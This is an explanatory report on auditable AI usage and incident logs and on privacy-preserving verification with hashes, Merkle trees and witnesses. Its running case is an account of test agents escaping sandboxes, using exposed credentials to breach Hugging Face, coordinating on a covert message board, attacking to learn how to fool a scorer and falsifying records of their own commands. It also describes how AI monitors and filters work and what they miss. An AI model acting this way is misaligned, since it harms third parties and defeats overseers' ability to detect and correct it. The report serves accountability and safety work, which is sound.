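# Opt-in, auditable records of AI use and incidents, and how to limit what a central party can learn from them

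## What would be recorded, who would read it, and whose privacy is at stake?

Companies that develop AI models keep detailed records of how their own staff and software agents use those models, and of what goes wrong. (An agent is a model that can issue commands, read the results and carry on without a person approving each step.) Outsiders need some of these records to check a developer's claims about its systems, especially systems that nobody outside the company can try. But the records also contain trade secrets, employees' work and data about people who have never dealt with the developer. Opt-in, auditable record-keeping is meant to give outsiders the evidence they need while protecting this information. Those entitled to decide choose what to share, the recipient can check whether it is genuine, and technical and legal limits keep the recipient from learning much else.

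### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026 agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The test, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software. OpenAI ran it on GPT-5.6 Sol and on a research model it never meant to release. The agents worked in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers without direct internet access. According to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, agents reached the public internet on 8 July through a flaw in Artifactory, the service that supplied them with software packages. Between 11 and 13 July they used Hugging Face credentials they had found exposed online, along with flaws in Hugging Face's own systems, to break in. They ran code on 41 of its production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

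Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated 16 July, attributed it to an autonomous agent system running on a model that the company could not identify. On 17 July OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the breach had affected its data. Two days later a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual credential activity in its own research systems. On 20 July OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on a third company's platform, and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them while responding to the attack. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, identifies this exchange as the moment OpenAI realised that the attack came from its own agents. OpenAI told Hugging Face that day and the public on 21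 July.

Evidence had built up inside OpenAI for weeks. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using Artifactory as an improvised message board, where agents left notes for one another. The team also saw agents breaking the rules by accessing the internet. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged agents scanning the internal network. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and to the message board, and on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. On 5 July, after agent traffic knocked Artifactory offline, responders found that someone had gained administrator control of it. They rebuilt the service, and the tests resumed on 7 July. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the leaders handling the July response did not know about the message board or what it meant.

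OpenAI had plenty of records, but no person or system read them in time and connected what different teams had seen. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) drew on about 1.2 million message-board entries and some 1,300 session records, many of them millions of tokens long (a token is a word or a piece of one). OpenAI itself says that its current automated monitoring of models' written reasoning would have paged security staff more than a day before the breach. It makes that claim in hindsight, and the independent investigation did not cover safeguards. Hugging Face had the most urgent reason to read OpenAI's records but did not know that they concerned it.

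### One session, and the terms for describing it

An invented example makes the vocabulary easier to follow. Ines, an engineer at an AI developer, opens a coding agent that runs on a model the company has not released. A customer, a chain of dental clinics, has complained that its uploads keep failing. Ines pastes in the complaint, grumbles that her manager has moved the deadline again, and asks for a fix. The agent reads fourteen files of the developer's source code and opens one of the failed uploads, which contains patients' appointments. It then finds a password for the clinics' own server in a settings file and tries to log in to fetch more examples, which nobody asked it to do. A firewall blocks the connection, and the agent goes on to repair the upload code.

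The *transcript* is the full record of that session: Ines's prompts, the agent's outputs, any reasoning it wrote down, and its tool calls (the commands it sent to other programs). The consent screen for *SWE-WhatIf* (2026), a study that replays volunteers' coding sessions with other agents, lists what an upload includes: every command the agent ran, its output, and the contents of every file the agent read or wrote. For Ines, that means the fourteen source files, the appointments and the password.

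A *log* is a collection of records in time order. It may hold whole transcripts, or one line per session with the time, the account and the model. Ines works for the company that built the model, so her session counts as *internal use*, which includes any use before release. Outsiders learn about internal use when the developer chooses to tell them. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* describes another unreleased OpenAI model that ignored an instruction to keep its test results private and posted them on GitHub, the code-hosting site. OpenAI appears to have disclosed this at least ten weeks later.

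An *incident* is an event in which an AI system caused harm or acted without authorisation. A *near miss* is an event that could have become an incident, but something stopped it or it did no harm. The blocked login is a near miss. If the clinics' server had accepted the password, the session would contain an incident, even if the agent had only looked around. The OECD's definition, as *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) summarises it, requires that harm occurred. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) contrasts such definitions with the one in SB 53, a 2025 Californian law, which also covers some cases where a model deceives its developer and so raises the risk of catastrophe, even though no one has been hurt. The definition affects what people record, so under one that requires harm, the message board that an OpenAI team noticed in May might never have entered an incident log.

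An *auditor* is anyone outside the team under scrutiny who tests its claims against evidence, such as an academic, a hired firm, or a colleague from another department. A *central party* is a body that receives records from many people or companies, such as a regulator, an industry exchange, or the developer's own analysts when they collect sessions from all staff. AI models now do much of the reading, and these may belong to yet another company. In *SWE-WhatIf* an OpenAI model reads the volunteers' chats, and Wijk and colleagues relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol agents to read their material. Hugging Face first tried commercial models on its attack logs, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests. It then ran an openly downloadable model on its own machines, which also kept the credentials in the logs inside the company.

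Sharing is *opt-in* if no data leaves until the person or organisation entitled to decide has agreed. *SWE-chat* (2026) is a public collection of real coding sessions from developers who turned on a tracking tool and pushed its logs to public repositories. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026), which samples from the collection, reports that it contains 5,851 sessions, including the agents' reasoning and code changes. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) uses a further 14,789 sessions, found by searching GitHub for the folder where a different tool saves chat histories. Those files were already public, but leaving a file where strangers can find it is a weaker form of agreement than giving it to a known recipient for a known purpose.

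### Who has something to protect

Ines worries about surveillance. Her transcript shows how late she worked, what she did not know how to do and what she thinks of her manager. Removing her name would only partly protect her. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026), a study of people's conversations with an AI reflection agent, found no direct identifiers in a scan of 17,930 turns. The researchers still kept the verbatim transcripts within the team because the text mentioned schools, employers and the first names of friends and family.

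A developer has to consider what rivals and courts could learn from its records. Its source code is a trade secret, and the agent's behaviour may hint at how the company trained the model. OpenAI removed some context about the training and use of its research model from the independent investigators' report, citing intellectual property. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, noted that OpenAI's own report also left out the specific prompt its researchers gave the agents. Records can also become evidence against the company that keeps them. OpenAI concedes in its report that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that Alabama's attorney general had subpoenaed the company that same week. A developer that expects its records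 to be used against it has a reason to share less, and perhaps to record less.

The clinics fear exposure because they have to keep a password secret and are accountable to their patients. Both the password and the patients appear in a session the clinics can't see. The patients have no contract with the developer and no reason to suspect that a transcript mentioning their appointments exists. The real case also involved outside parties. In a July update to its first public statement, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models had also got into four accounts on four other services during the attack.

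Besides secrecy, people in this position may need the record itself, to learn what happened to them. Early summaries are a poor substitute. OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026), an entry in a public incident monitor, includes an AI-generated summary stating that nobody stole customer data. But according to OpenAI's later investigation, the agents did copy private material, including a 16 MB benchmark archive that they encrypted and re-uploaded in five parts to a public dataset. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, says the customer content they accessed consisted of five datasets and some records of search queries.

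### Content, facts and counts

Records of the same session can differ enormously in how much they give away. Ines's evening might appear in any of these forms:

| Kind of record | What it would hold |
|---|---|
| Content | Her messages, the agent's reasoning and replies, the source files, the appointments, the password, the attempted login |
| Facts about the session | Engineer no. 418; unreleased model; 21:40 to 23:05; 62 tool calls; one outbound connection blocked at 22:31 |
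| Counts | 4,100 sessions this week; three blocked connections |

A reader can reconstruct nearly everything from the content, and the sensitive parts are hard to remove. Before releasing *SWE-chat*, its compilers ran one program over every message to strip out names, email addresses and phone numbers, and another to strip out passwords and access keys. Such tools look for patterns, and *Commercial Intent in Human-AI Conversations* (2026) warns that they can miss identifiers that depend on context, so someone also has to review the text. A filter would catch a patient's phone number but could easily miss "the mayor's root canal". It would also leave the fourteen source files untouched, because trade secrets do not look like personal data.

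Facts about a session can identify a person when someone links them to another source. Suppose that the log replaces Ines's name with a number, but the company's code repository shows that she submitted a repair to the upload code at 23:02. Anyone who can see both can tell that the session was hers, and can follow the number through every other session in the log. Linking also helps auditors. OpenAI and Hugging Face used it to establish that they were probably investigating the same event, based on matching credentials, the network name of OpenAI's Artifactory server and a single account on a third company's platform. Neither had to read the other's full records. A system that made linking impossible would have delayed that discovery. Readers can also sometimes work out facts that a record omits. The transcripts that OpenAI gave Wijk and colleagues had no times for individual actions, but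 the investigators worked out approximate ones.

Counts reveal the least of any kind of record, but they still reveal something. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* reproduces daily totals of the intruder's reconstructed actions from 9 to 13 July: 3,779, 1,135, 7,677, 3,892 and 1,130. A reader can see that the activity peaked on Saturday the 11th, but not what the agents took or why. Counts reveal more when they cover a small group. OpenAI says that only a small number of its staff used the research model behind the breach, so a weekly tally of blocked connections for such a model would nearly identify an individual employee. A competitor would also learn from the tally that the model exists and how heavily the company uses it.

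### How much a check requires

Which records an auditor needs depends on the claim being checked. If the developer tells the clinics that its agent never got into their server, the firewall's entry for 22:31 is nearly enough to settle whether it did, provided that the entry is genuine and no others are missing. If the developer says that the agent was only trying to be helpful, the auditor has to read the agent's reasoning.

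The breach is an example of the second sort. OpenAI said in its statement of 21 July that the models were fixated on finding test solutions and looked for them in Hugging Face's database. After studying the agents' raw reasoning, Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents could already produce the answers and had attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, so that they could fool it. A table of times or daily totals could not have shown this. Even content should be read with some suspicion, because in about 7% of the transcripts agents had falsified the record of some of their own commands, in what looked like small trials of the technique.

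An auditor must be able to check a claim, but no recipient should learn more than the check requires, and these aims are in tension. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out that when incident records stay inside the company, outsiders can neither analyse them nor hold the developer to account, and developers have little incentive to share some of what they find. But if the company handed over everything, a regulator who only wanted to know whether a firewall had worked would also see dental patients' appointments. Nobody can be sure in advance which entries a check will require. On 12 May, for example, an OpenAI agent left a note in Artifactory asking whether anyone had a missing protein database file. This was the first post on the message board, but it seemed so trivial that a strict rule of minimal disclosure would probably have kept it from any auditor.

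## What do AI developers record about their own use of their models?

A developer decides separately which sessions to store and which to read. Storing is easier, because an agent produces a transcript as it works and engineers want one for debugging. Reading takes staff time or a second model, and most of the gaps that companies have admitted to are in reading. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, from the research organisation GovAI, describes the usual method, called offline monitoring. An AI monitor reads transcripts after the agent has acted and flags suspicious ones, then staff review those and decide what to do. GovAI knows of only two developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, that have published anything about their own offline monitoring.

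### What Anthropic and OpenAI have disclosed

Anthropic has given more detail. In February 2026 the contents page of a risk report by Anthropic listed automatic offline monitoring only for Claude Code, its coding agent, alongside security monitoring, checks on proposed code changes and whatever staff happened to notice. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published in April, describes a broader system for Claude Mythos Preview, a model that staff were using heavily for coding and data generation. One monitor reads only what the agent wrote, including its reasoning. Another also reads the prompts. How much they read depends on the scaffold, the software that turns a model into an agent:

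| Internal traffic | Monitor that reads outputs | Monitor that reads prompts and outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Most common agent scaffolds | All outputs with extended reasoning | 25% of exchanges in which the agent takes an action |
| Other traffic with signs of tool use | 5% of outputs with extended reasoning | 0.2% |
| Any traffic | No further sample | A further 0.02%, plus everything the other monitor flags |

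These rates apply to "most internal users", and the public text does not identify the rest. Anthropic says that even the 25% sample covers a majority of prompts from the common scaffolds, since most sessions involve many actions.

People read very little of this. The monitor that reads prompts flags about 1% of exchanges, and a later filter discards 95% of those flags, which leaves about 50 exchanges in every 100,000. Another tool summarises the most worrying cases, and researchers read around 50 agent runs a week. Twice, Mythos Preview inadvertently deleted large numbers of jobs from a computing cluster. The monitor flagged both incidents, but the filter discarded them before they reached a researcher, probably because it prioritises the kinds of behaviour that Anthropic considers most dangerous.

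In April this system did not cover most evaluations, or reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives scores. Anthropic monitored reinforcement learning separately, and stored all of those training runs and most evaluation runs so that staff could investigate them later. In July OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face breach prompted Anthropic to search its own evaluation records, and it found three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), dated 31 August, acknowledges that the company's earlier work on monitoring had overlooked evaluations, especially those run by third parties. Anthropic had monitored some high-risk evaluations, a few of them in real time, but had generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. It has since extended offline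 monitoring to most other forms of internal agent use, and is building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker safeguards.

OpenAI's written commitments are looser. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European rules, applies to released models and only "in some cases" to internal use, where the risk is that a model gets around human oversight. OpenAI limits access to unreleased models to authorised staff and says that this access is subject to monitoring, and that the *granting* of access "may be monitored and logged". A record of who received access would show that Ines could use the unreleased model, but not that her agent tried a password it had found. OpenAI's practice clearly goes further than this wording, since it had transcripts and message-board entries to give to Wijk and colleagues, but outsiders can hold the company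 only to what it has promised.

Neither company says in these accounts how long it keeps internal transcripts, and a search can only find what the company still holds. Anthropic's first search covered 141,006 evaluation runs. In a follow-up letter, the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, complained that Anthropic had not fully answered what period, models and types of evaluation those runs covered, or whether it could now say that the three incidents were the only ones. Without the dates, outsiders can't tell whether the three incidents came from a few weeks of runs or several years.

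The companies also say little about who may read a transcript. At Anthropic, the researchers who work on controlling AI systems read the flagged runs and escalate some of them, and staff discuss strange behaviour on the company's internal chat service. Anthropic does not say which other employees could look up Ines's session, or whether she would know if they did. It also leaves descriptions of some gaps in its monitoring out of the public report, because future models might learn about them from search results or training data. That is a sensible precaution, but readers of the public version cannot judge how serious those gaps are.

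GovAI concludes that outsiders cannot assess how well either system works. Both companies test their monitors on synthetic attacks, which are transcripts written to resemble those of a misbehaving agent. Anthropic reports how many of these the monitors flag, but says much less about how many get through the later filters. In its one test of that stage, four of five planted transcripts got through. OpenAI reports that its monitor caught everything that employees had independently flagged, but this would be unimpressive if employees notice only blatant cases. GovAI wants developers to publish the share of outputs they monitor for each kind of use, the share of synthetic attacks that reach a human reviewer, the share of those that reviewers escalate, and the delay between an attack and its detection. It also wants the synthetic attacks to resemble real ones, because the percentages would otherwise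 mean little. Developers could publish all of these figures without showing anyone a transcript.

### Should developers log all internal use?

*AI companies’ unmonitored internal AI use poses serious risks*, an essay on the discussion site LessWrong, argues that developers should monitor their own use of their models. Staff use unreleased models to write security-critical code and analyse the results of safety tests, so a deceptive model could weaken the controls meant to contain it. The essay compares an AI developer to a laboratory that studies new pathogens, where a lapse inside the building can harm people elsewhere, rather than to a carmaker, which can drive a faulty prototype around its own grounds without endangering anyone outside. One reader thought test flights were a better comparison, but the author replied that the pathogen comparison also conveys that a breach might be irreversible.

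The essay recommends that companies, at a minimum, log all internal use of their most capable models, analyse the logs for signs of scheming (a model covertly working against the people it serves) and follow up on anything that looks worrying. It predicts that companies will soon also need systems that can interrupt an agent in real time.

Events in 2026 have strengthened the case for storing everything. Anthropic could look for break-ins in July only because it had kept runs it had not reviewed properly at the time. Some models will also never have outside users to notice problems. *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary by thezvi, says that Anthropic's August risk report describes a model somewhat more capable than Claude Mythos 5 that will remain internal. It also lists, among the report's admissions, a case of unmonitored and unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources. If such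 agents leave no log, the company has to reconstruct their actions from traces on other systems.

The main objection is cost, most of which comes from reading the logs. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* calls Anthropic's account of its later, much larger search a demonstration of "how expensive knowing is". It also points out that legal duties to report an incident begin when the company knows about it. A developer can therefore avoid both the expense of a search and possible reporting duties by leaving its logs unread. Requiring developers to keep logs does little to change this unless someone is also required to read them.

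Keeping fewer records can make a later search take more work. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a setting that Anthropic meant only for internal use but also applied to about 50,000 contractors. The setting stopped the company's filters from blocking dangerous requests and from recording what they would have flagged. Anthropic still had the raw transcripts, so it later ran another model, Claude Sonnet 5, over the contractors' side of the conversations. With a one-line entry for each flag, reviewers would have known where to start.

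Privacy and security risks are harder to reduce. A complete log of internal use would put the private material from every session like Ines's in one place, where it would be an obvious target for thieves. Reading only a sample does not solve this, because the company must still store the rest. Restricting who can open the log reduces the risk but makes the log harder to search.

### Searching transcripts that few people may open

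Companies already limit which of their staff can read which transcripts. Transcripts from the team that trains new models contain methods that the company hides from rivals and most employees. Transcripts from tests of whether a model can help with weapons or cyberattacks could themselves be dangerous. OpenAI limits who can use its unreleased models, and Anthropic has been reducing the number of people and programs with standing access to customer data. As a result, the safety researcher best able to recognise a scheming model may not be allowed to read the transcripts that show the scheming.

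Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, has proposed a way to search such transcripts for any case where a model acts covertly, or reasons about acting covertly, against the goals of its developer or user. This includes a model that pretends to be unable to do a task, even if its motive is harmless, but not one that openly refuses.

The search begins with internal transcripts that anyone in the company may read, because the people tuning the system will have to look at many of them. If the company has stored fewer than a million, it should collect more for a few weeks until it reaches that number. Researchers first scan a batch of perhaps 10,000 with simple tools. One tool searches for about ten telltale words, such as "sabotage", which OpenAI's o1 model often used when it schemed in earlier tests. Another is a cheap, fast model that scores each transcript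 from 1 to 100 for how much it looks like scheming. Researchers try many versions of the model's instructions and calibrate it on known examples. Since nearly all the transcripts in a batch will probably be harmless, they draw several batches and keep the most suspicious transcripts from each to practise on.

When the classifiers work well, the company runs them on restricted transcripts through a tool that hides the raw text from the researchers, such as Anthropic's Clio, which groups and summarises conversations. The researchers start with the highest-scoring transcripts. If one looks like serious scheming, they ask someone who already has access to read it and confirm whether it is. Where possible, that person adds a redacted or summarised version to a shared collection. If even the highest-scoring transcripts are harmless, the team can stop and try again in a few months. Otherwise, it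 studies why the model schemed and estimates how often it does so.

The search needs so many transcripts because scheming may be rare. Apollo guesses in its proposal that scheming might occur in about one session in 10,000. At that rate, a batch of 10,000 transcripts has roughly a 63% chance of containing at least one case, while a million would contain about 100. If the classifier flagged 1% of sessions, as Anthropic's monitor does, reviewers of a million transcripts would face 10,000 flags, and about 9,900 of them would be false alarms even if the classifier caught every case. The scores help reviewers decide which flags to read first.

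The proposal protects restricted work well because new readers can't open a transcript unless a classifier flags it, but this rule also limits what reviewers can find. Classifiers tuned on ordinary sessions may do worse on a training team's specialised work, and checking only flagged transcripts would not reveal this. The person who confirms a flag may also belong to the team whose project would suffer if the flag were correct. A company could address both problems by having a cleared reader from another team check the flagged transcripts and some of the unflagged ones, though this would expose more private material. Apollo expected a basic version to take less than a week where the tools already exist. It offered to advise but doubted that developers would give it large amounts of internal data.

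### Finding misbehaviour from users' reactions

Classifiers that look for scheming depend on someone having described the problem in advance. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026), an OpenAI study, started instead from ChatGPT users' reactions. It used past conversations with customers whose settings allowed the company to use their data to improve its models. AI judges looked for conversations in which the user's mood got worse, then considered whether ChatGPT had done anything wrong that might explain the change. They quoted their evidence and grouped similar cases.

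Conversations in which the mood deteriorated were about twice as likely to contain a violation of the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave. In one, ChatGPT repeatedly promised to keep working in the background, which it could not do, while the user waited for hours. In another, a user asked for a spreadsheet macro to delete selected data, and the code deleted entire rows without a backup. A reviewer might have thought the code reasonable without seeing the user's dismay, which showed that it was not what they had asked for.

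Sheahan also tested the judges on conversations from real use and from deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour, and included a larger share of problem cases than occurs in practice. The judges rated the severity of each problem from 0 to 7, and Sheahan compared their ratings with those of human experts. GPT-5 matched the experts more closely than o3, an earlier OpenAI model, and o3 did better than o1. The newer judges also found more of the real problems without raising more false alarms. Without being told what to expect, the judges picked up known differences between ChatGPT's models, for example that GPT-5's tone is less colloquial than GPT-4o's.

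The doubling makes a falling mood a useful place to start looking, but Sheahan does not say how common violations were in either group, so the figure can't be used to estimate how many problems the method misses. The method would also miss problems that leave the user content, which is a serious weakness for internal use. Ines would be pleased with her repaired upload code and might never learn about the attempted login, and an agent that works overnight has no user present whose mood could fall. Applying the method to staff would also require a model to track how employees feel as they work, which many would find more intrusive than a search for stray passwords. The customers in Sheahan's study had a setting that kept their conversations out of it, and a developer that copied the method internally would have to decide whether to give its employees the same option.

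### The fields an investigator needs

Even a complete transcript leaves out facts that an investigator needs, such as which version of the model was running and who had approved its use. Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, imagine a bank whose chatbot recommends an unsuitable mortgage. To find out what went wrong, the bank has to know which version of the model answered the customer, which prompt templates and settings were active, which customers had access to it, who approved that, and whether anyone had made an emergency change. In many organisations this information is scattered across code systems, configuration files and emails. Ojewale and colleagues propose a single log in which every entry has the same core fields. The right-hand column below applies them to Ines's session:

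| Field | What it records | Entry for the blocked login |
|---|---|---|
| event_id, timestamp | A unique label and the time | No. 88213, 22:31 |
| system, actor | Where the event happened and who or what caused it | Outbound firewall; coding agent, session of engineer no. 418 |
| event_type | The kind of event | Guardrail triggered |
| model_id, dataset_id, deployment_id | The exact model, data and installation involved | Unreleased model, build 7; no dataset; internal coding tool |
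| details | Anything specific to the event | Login to a customer's server refused; location of the full transcript |
| prev_hash, curr_hash | Short values computed from the entries, which make later changes detectable | Two strings of characters |
| sig (optional) | A digital signature from whoever wrote the entry | The firewall's signature |

The log also records human decisions as events. Each approval, waiver of a normal safeguard or formal statement (for example, that an evaluation is complete) gets an entry that names the person responsible and gives their reasons, the systems covered and any conditions. This might have helped OpenAI in June, when on-call staff advised that the ExploitGym run could continue. If an entry giving their reasons had been filed under the same test as the message-board reports, the July responders could have found it, though they would still have had to look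 for it.

Ojewale and colleagues suggest protecting privacy by having routine entries hold a redacted summary or a hash (a short value computed from the text), along with a pointer to a fuller log that has stricter access. The trail shows the order of events but not why they happened, so an auditor who needs the agent's reasons would have to consult the fuller log.

### Who inside the company checks

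Somebody has to test whether these records exist and whether anyone acts on them. Many large companies give this work to internal auditors. These are employees or contractors who report to the board rather than to the managers whose work they examine. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) found little evidence that existing outside checks on AI developers cover organisational controls, and says these checks largely leave out the risks of using models internally before release.

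A developer has to choose what its auditors will examine. They could test the models themselves, for example by checking whether filters reliably block dangerous requests, but this requires scarce specialists and the results quickly go out of date. They could examine the systems around the models, checking whether logs capture the interactions that matter and whether alerts lead to action. Ordinary security auditors have many of the skills for this. Or they could review how the company makes decisions, including who can stop a release. This is the cheapest option, but also the easiest to pass with paperwork alone. Gomez and colleagues cite the credit agency Equifax, which had documented its risks and procedures before its 2017 breach but left known flaws unpatched. For internal logs, auditing the surrounding systems seems the most useful first step. At OpenAI, such an audit could have tested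 whether a warning that one team saw in May would reach the people handling an emergency in July.

The company must also decide whom to employ as auditors. Its own staff can read sensitive records without the records leaving the company, but outsiders may suspect them of going easy on their employer. Auditors recruited from a safety team might have to judge controls they had designed, so Gomez and colleagues suggest a cooling-off period. An outside firm looks more independent, but it may want to sell the company other services, and it will see too little unless confidential data leaves the company. Gomez and colleagues favour a mixture, in which a chief audit executive inside the company brings in specialists as needed. Anthropic did something similar when METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the company's analysis of the risk that its models might sabotage its work. METR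 relied mainly on Anthropic's answers about detailed assumptions and did not inspect most of the sensitive evidence directly, which protected Anthropic's secrets but left METR dependent on what the company told it. Placing an outside evaluator inside the company for a time, as some developers have begun to do, would reduce that dependence.

Internal audits usually follow an annual plan, which is awkward because major models appear roughly every 110 days. Gomez and colleagues suggest annual reviews for slow-moving matters such as who makes decisions, quarterly reviews for the riskiest areas or after a serious incident, and rapid reviews of six to eight weeks when something unexpected happens. Software could check some controls continuously. More frequent audits take engineers and safety staff away from their work, and people may stop taking requests for evidence seriously if they are constant.

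Auditors' access raises the same privacy problem as any other reader's. Policies and organisation charts reveal little, but an auditor who wants to know whether monitoring works will eventually need logs and perhaps transcripts. Gomez and colleagues propose giving different auditors different levels of access, having them work in a secure room from which they cannot remove data, and limiting how long they have access and how much they can retrieve. Ojewale and colleagues would also log every export of evidence, so there would be a record if an auditor opened Ines's transcript.

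## How can an outsider check that a log is unaltered and complete without reading it?

An auditor who isn't allowed to read a developer's log can still detect changes to it. The developer computes a short value from the log and gives it to the auditor immediately. If the auditor later needs an entry, the developer discloses it and the auditor checks it against the value. The check fails if anyone has changed, removed or reordered entries since the value was computed. It can't establish that the log is complete, because the developer can compute a valid value from a log that never included the event in question.

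### Hashes and commitments

A hash function turns any piece of data, from one line to a million transcripts, into a short value of fixed length. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces 256 bits, which people usually write as 64 characters. The same input always gives the same hash, and changing one comma gives a completely different hash. Nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same SHA-256 hash. If the developer gives an auditor the hash of Ines's transcript on Monday, the developer can't produce an edited transcript with the same hash on Friday.

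A *commitment* is a short value that fixes a record's content without revealing it. It must be binding, so that the developer can't later pass off a different record as the original, and hiding, so that the recipient learns nothing about the record before the developer shows it. A plain hash is binding. Kao (2026), in *Constant-Size Cryptographic Evidence Structures for Regulated AI Workflows*, proves this for audit records made of several hashed fields by showing that anyone who could make one such record fit two different events would have found two inputs with the same hash.

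But a plain hash hides a record only if nobody can guess what the record contains. Suppose that a firewall entry gives the minute, the engineer's number and whether the connection went through. With 1,440 minutes in a day, 1,000 engineers and two outcomes, there are only 2.88 million possible entries. A laptop can hash all of them in seconds and see which one matches. The developer prevents this by adding a *salt*, a long random string, before hashing:

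commitment = H(salt ‖ record)

Here H is the hash function and ‖ means joining two strings. With a 256-bit salt, a guesser would have 2²⁵⁶ possible salts to test for each possible record, which is too many to try. To open the commitment, the developer hands over the record and its salt. Each record needs its own salt, because otherwise opening one would expose the others to guessing.

Random salts make it hard for people to find entries about themselves. Valsorda, in *Building a Transparent Keyserver*, describes a public directory where users look up one another's encryption keys by email address. Every change goes into a public log, so users can check whether anyone has registered a false key in their name. Plain hashes of the email addresses would let a spammer test a long list of addresses offline, while random salts would stop users from recognising their own entries. Valsorda instead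 used a verifiable random function, a kind of hash that only the operator can compute but anyone can check. A guesser then has to send each guess to the operator's server, which can limit the number of requests. A developer could use the same method to let the dental clinics find entries about their server without letting everyone else search for them.

The length of a record can also reveal something about its contents. Kao notes that an unusually large record in a medical log may hold a scan or a long clinical note, and so proposes audit records that are all the same size.

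### Chains and trees

The simplest way to protect a growing log is a hash chain, in which each entry includes the hash of the one before. The log format from Ojewale and colleagues has a previous-hash field for this purpose. If someone alters the third entry, its hash no longer matches the value stored in the fourth. Correcting the fourth entry breaks its link with the fifth, and so on to the end of the log. An operator can recompute all the later links, so the chain reveals tampering only if someone outside holds a recent hash. Checking is also slow, because an auditor who wants to confirm one early entry in a log of a million has to work through every link after it.

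A Merkle tree makes the check much shorter. Suppose that the firewall made eight entries on the evening of Ines's session, and that the fourth is the blocked login. The developer salts and hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs until one value is left, the root:

```
                       root
               /                 \
          h1234                   h5678
         /     \                 /     \
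      h12       h34           h56       h78
     /   \     /   \         /   \     /   \
    h1   h2   h3   h4       h5   h6   h7   h8
```

The developer publishes the root that night. Months later, it shows the clinics the fourth entry. To let them check that the entry was in the log, it also gives them the entry's salt and the hashes h3, h12 and h5678. The clinics compute h4 from the entry and salt, then hash h3 and h4 together to get h34. They hash h12 and h34 together to get h1234, then hash h1234 and h5678 together. If the result equals the published root, the entry was in the log that night and nobody has changed it since.

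These three hashes are an *inclusion proof*. Doubling the size of the log adds one hash to the proof, so a log of a million entries needs about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes. The clinics can learn from the proof roughly how long the log is and where their entry sits in it, but nothing about the contents of the other entries if the developer salted them. Without a salt, the clinics could guess at the third entry and check their guesses against h3.

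A *consistency proof* shows that a newer version of the log contains everything in an older one. Suppose the developer also published a root when the log had only six entries. That root was the hash of h1234 and h56. The developer now gives the auditor h1234, h56 and h78. Hashing h1234 with h56 must give the old root. Hashing h56 with h78 gives h5678, and hashing h1234 with h5678 must give the new root. Both calculations use the same h1234 and h56, so if both results match the published roots, the first six entries are unchanged. If the developer had altered the second entry since then, h1234 would be different and no single value would fit both roots. For a log of a million entries, the developer needs to supply at most 21 hashes.

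### Different logs for different people

These proofs are enough only if everyone holds the same root. A dishonest developer could keep two logs, one with the blocked login and one without, and give the clinics a root from one and a regulator a root from the other. Every proof that the clinics or the regulator requested would still be valid. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling acknowledge in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, a specification for public logs of website certificates, that their auditing methods can't detect this kind of deception, so users must trust each log's operator unless some other mechanism exposes the deception.

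If the developer signs its roots, the clinics and the regulator can compare them. Two different signed roots for the same number of entries prove that the developer kept two versions of the log. But the clinics may not know that the regulator has a root to compare.

Independent *witnesses* make the comparison on everyone's behalf. A witness stores the latest root it has seen from a log. When the operator presents a newer one, the witness asks for a consistency proof and signs the root only if the proof is valid. Recipients reject any root without enough witness signatures. In Valsorda's directory, a root needs signatures from two of three witnesses. Any two pairs of these witnesses share a member, so the operator can get conflicting roots signed only if that member breaks the rules. If three signatures out of ten were enough, separate groups of three could honestly sign conflicting roots.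 Valsorda therefore advises that the people monitoring the log regularly receive signatures from at least eight of the ten, because any eight witnesses overlap with any three.

The witnesses also have to be independent of the operator. One of the three witnesses in Valsorda's demonstration belongs to Geomys, the organisation that runs the directory. If Geomys were dishonest, its witness could sign one version of the directory alongside the second witness and another alongside the third. An AI developer that wanted outsiders to believe its log would have to require signatures from at least two witnesses it did not control.

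A witness needs only roots and proofs, so it would never see Ines's messages. It would learn how many entries the log holds, which could reveal how heavily a developer uses an unreleased model unless the log mixes several systems. It can't check whether the entries are true. Transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* assigns that check to auditors who understand the material, and reports that custodians around the world hold 15 dedicated witness devices, all backed by a single team at Google. Transparency.dev and the independent operator behind IPng's *Certificate Transparency* page both run test witnesses and describe their production versions as unfinished.

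### What happened with website certificates

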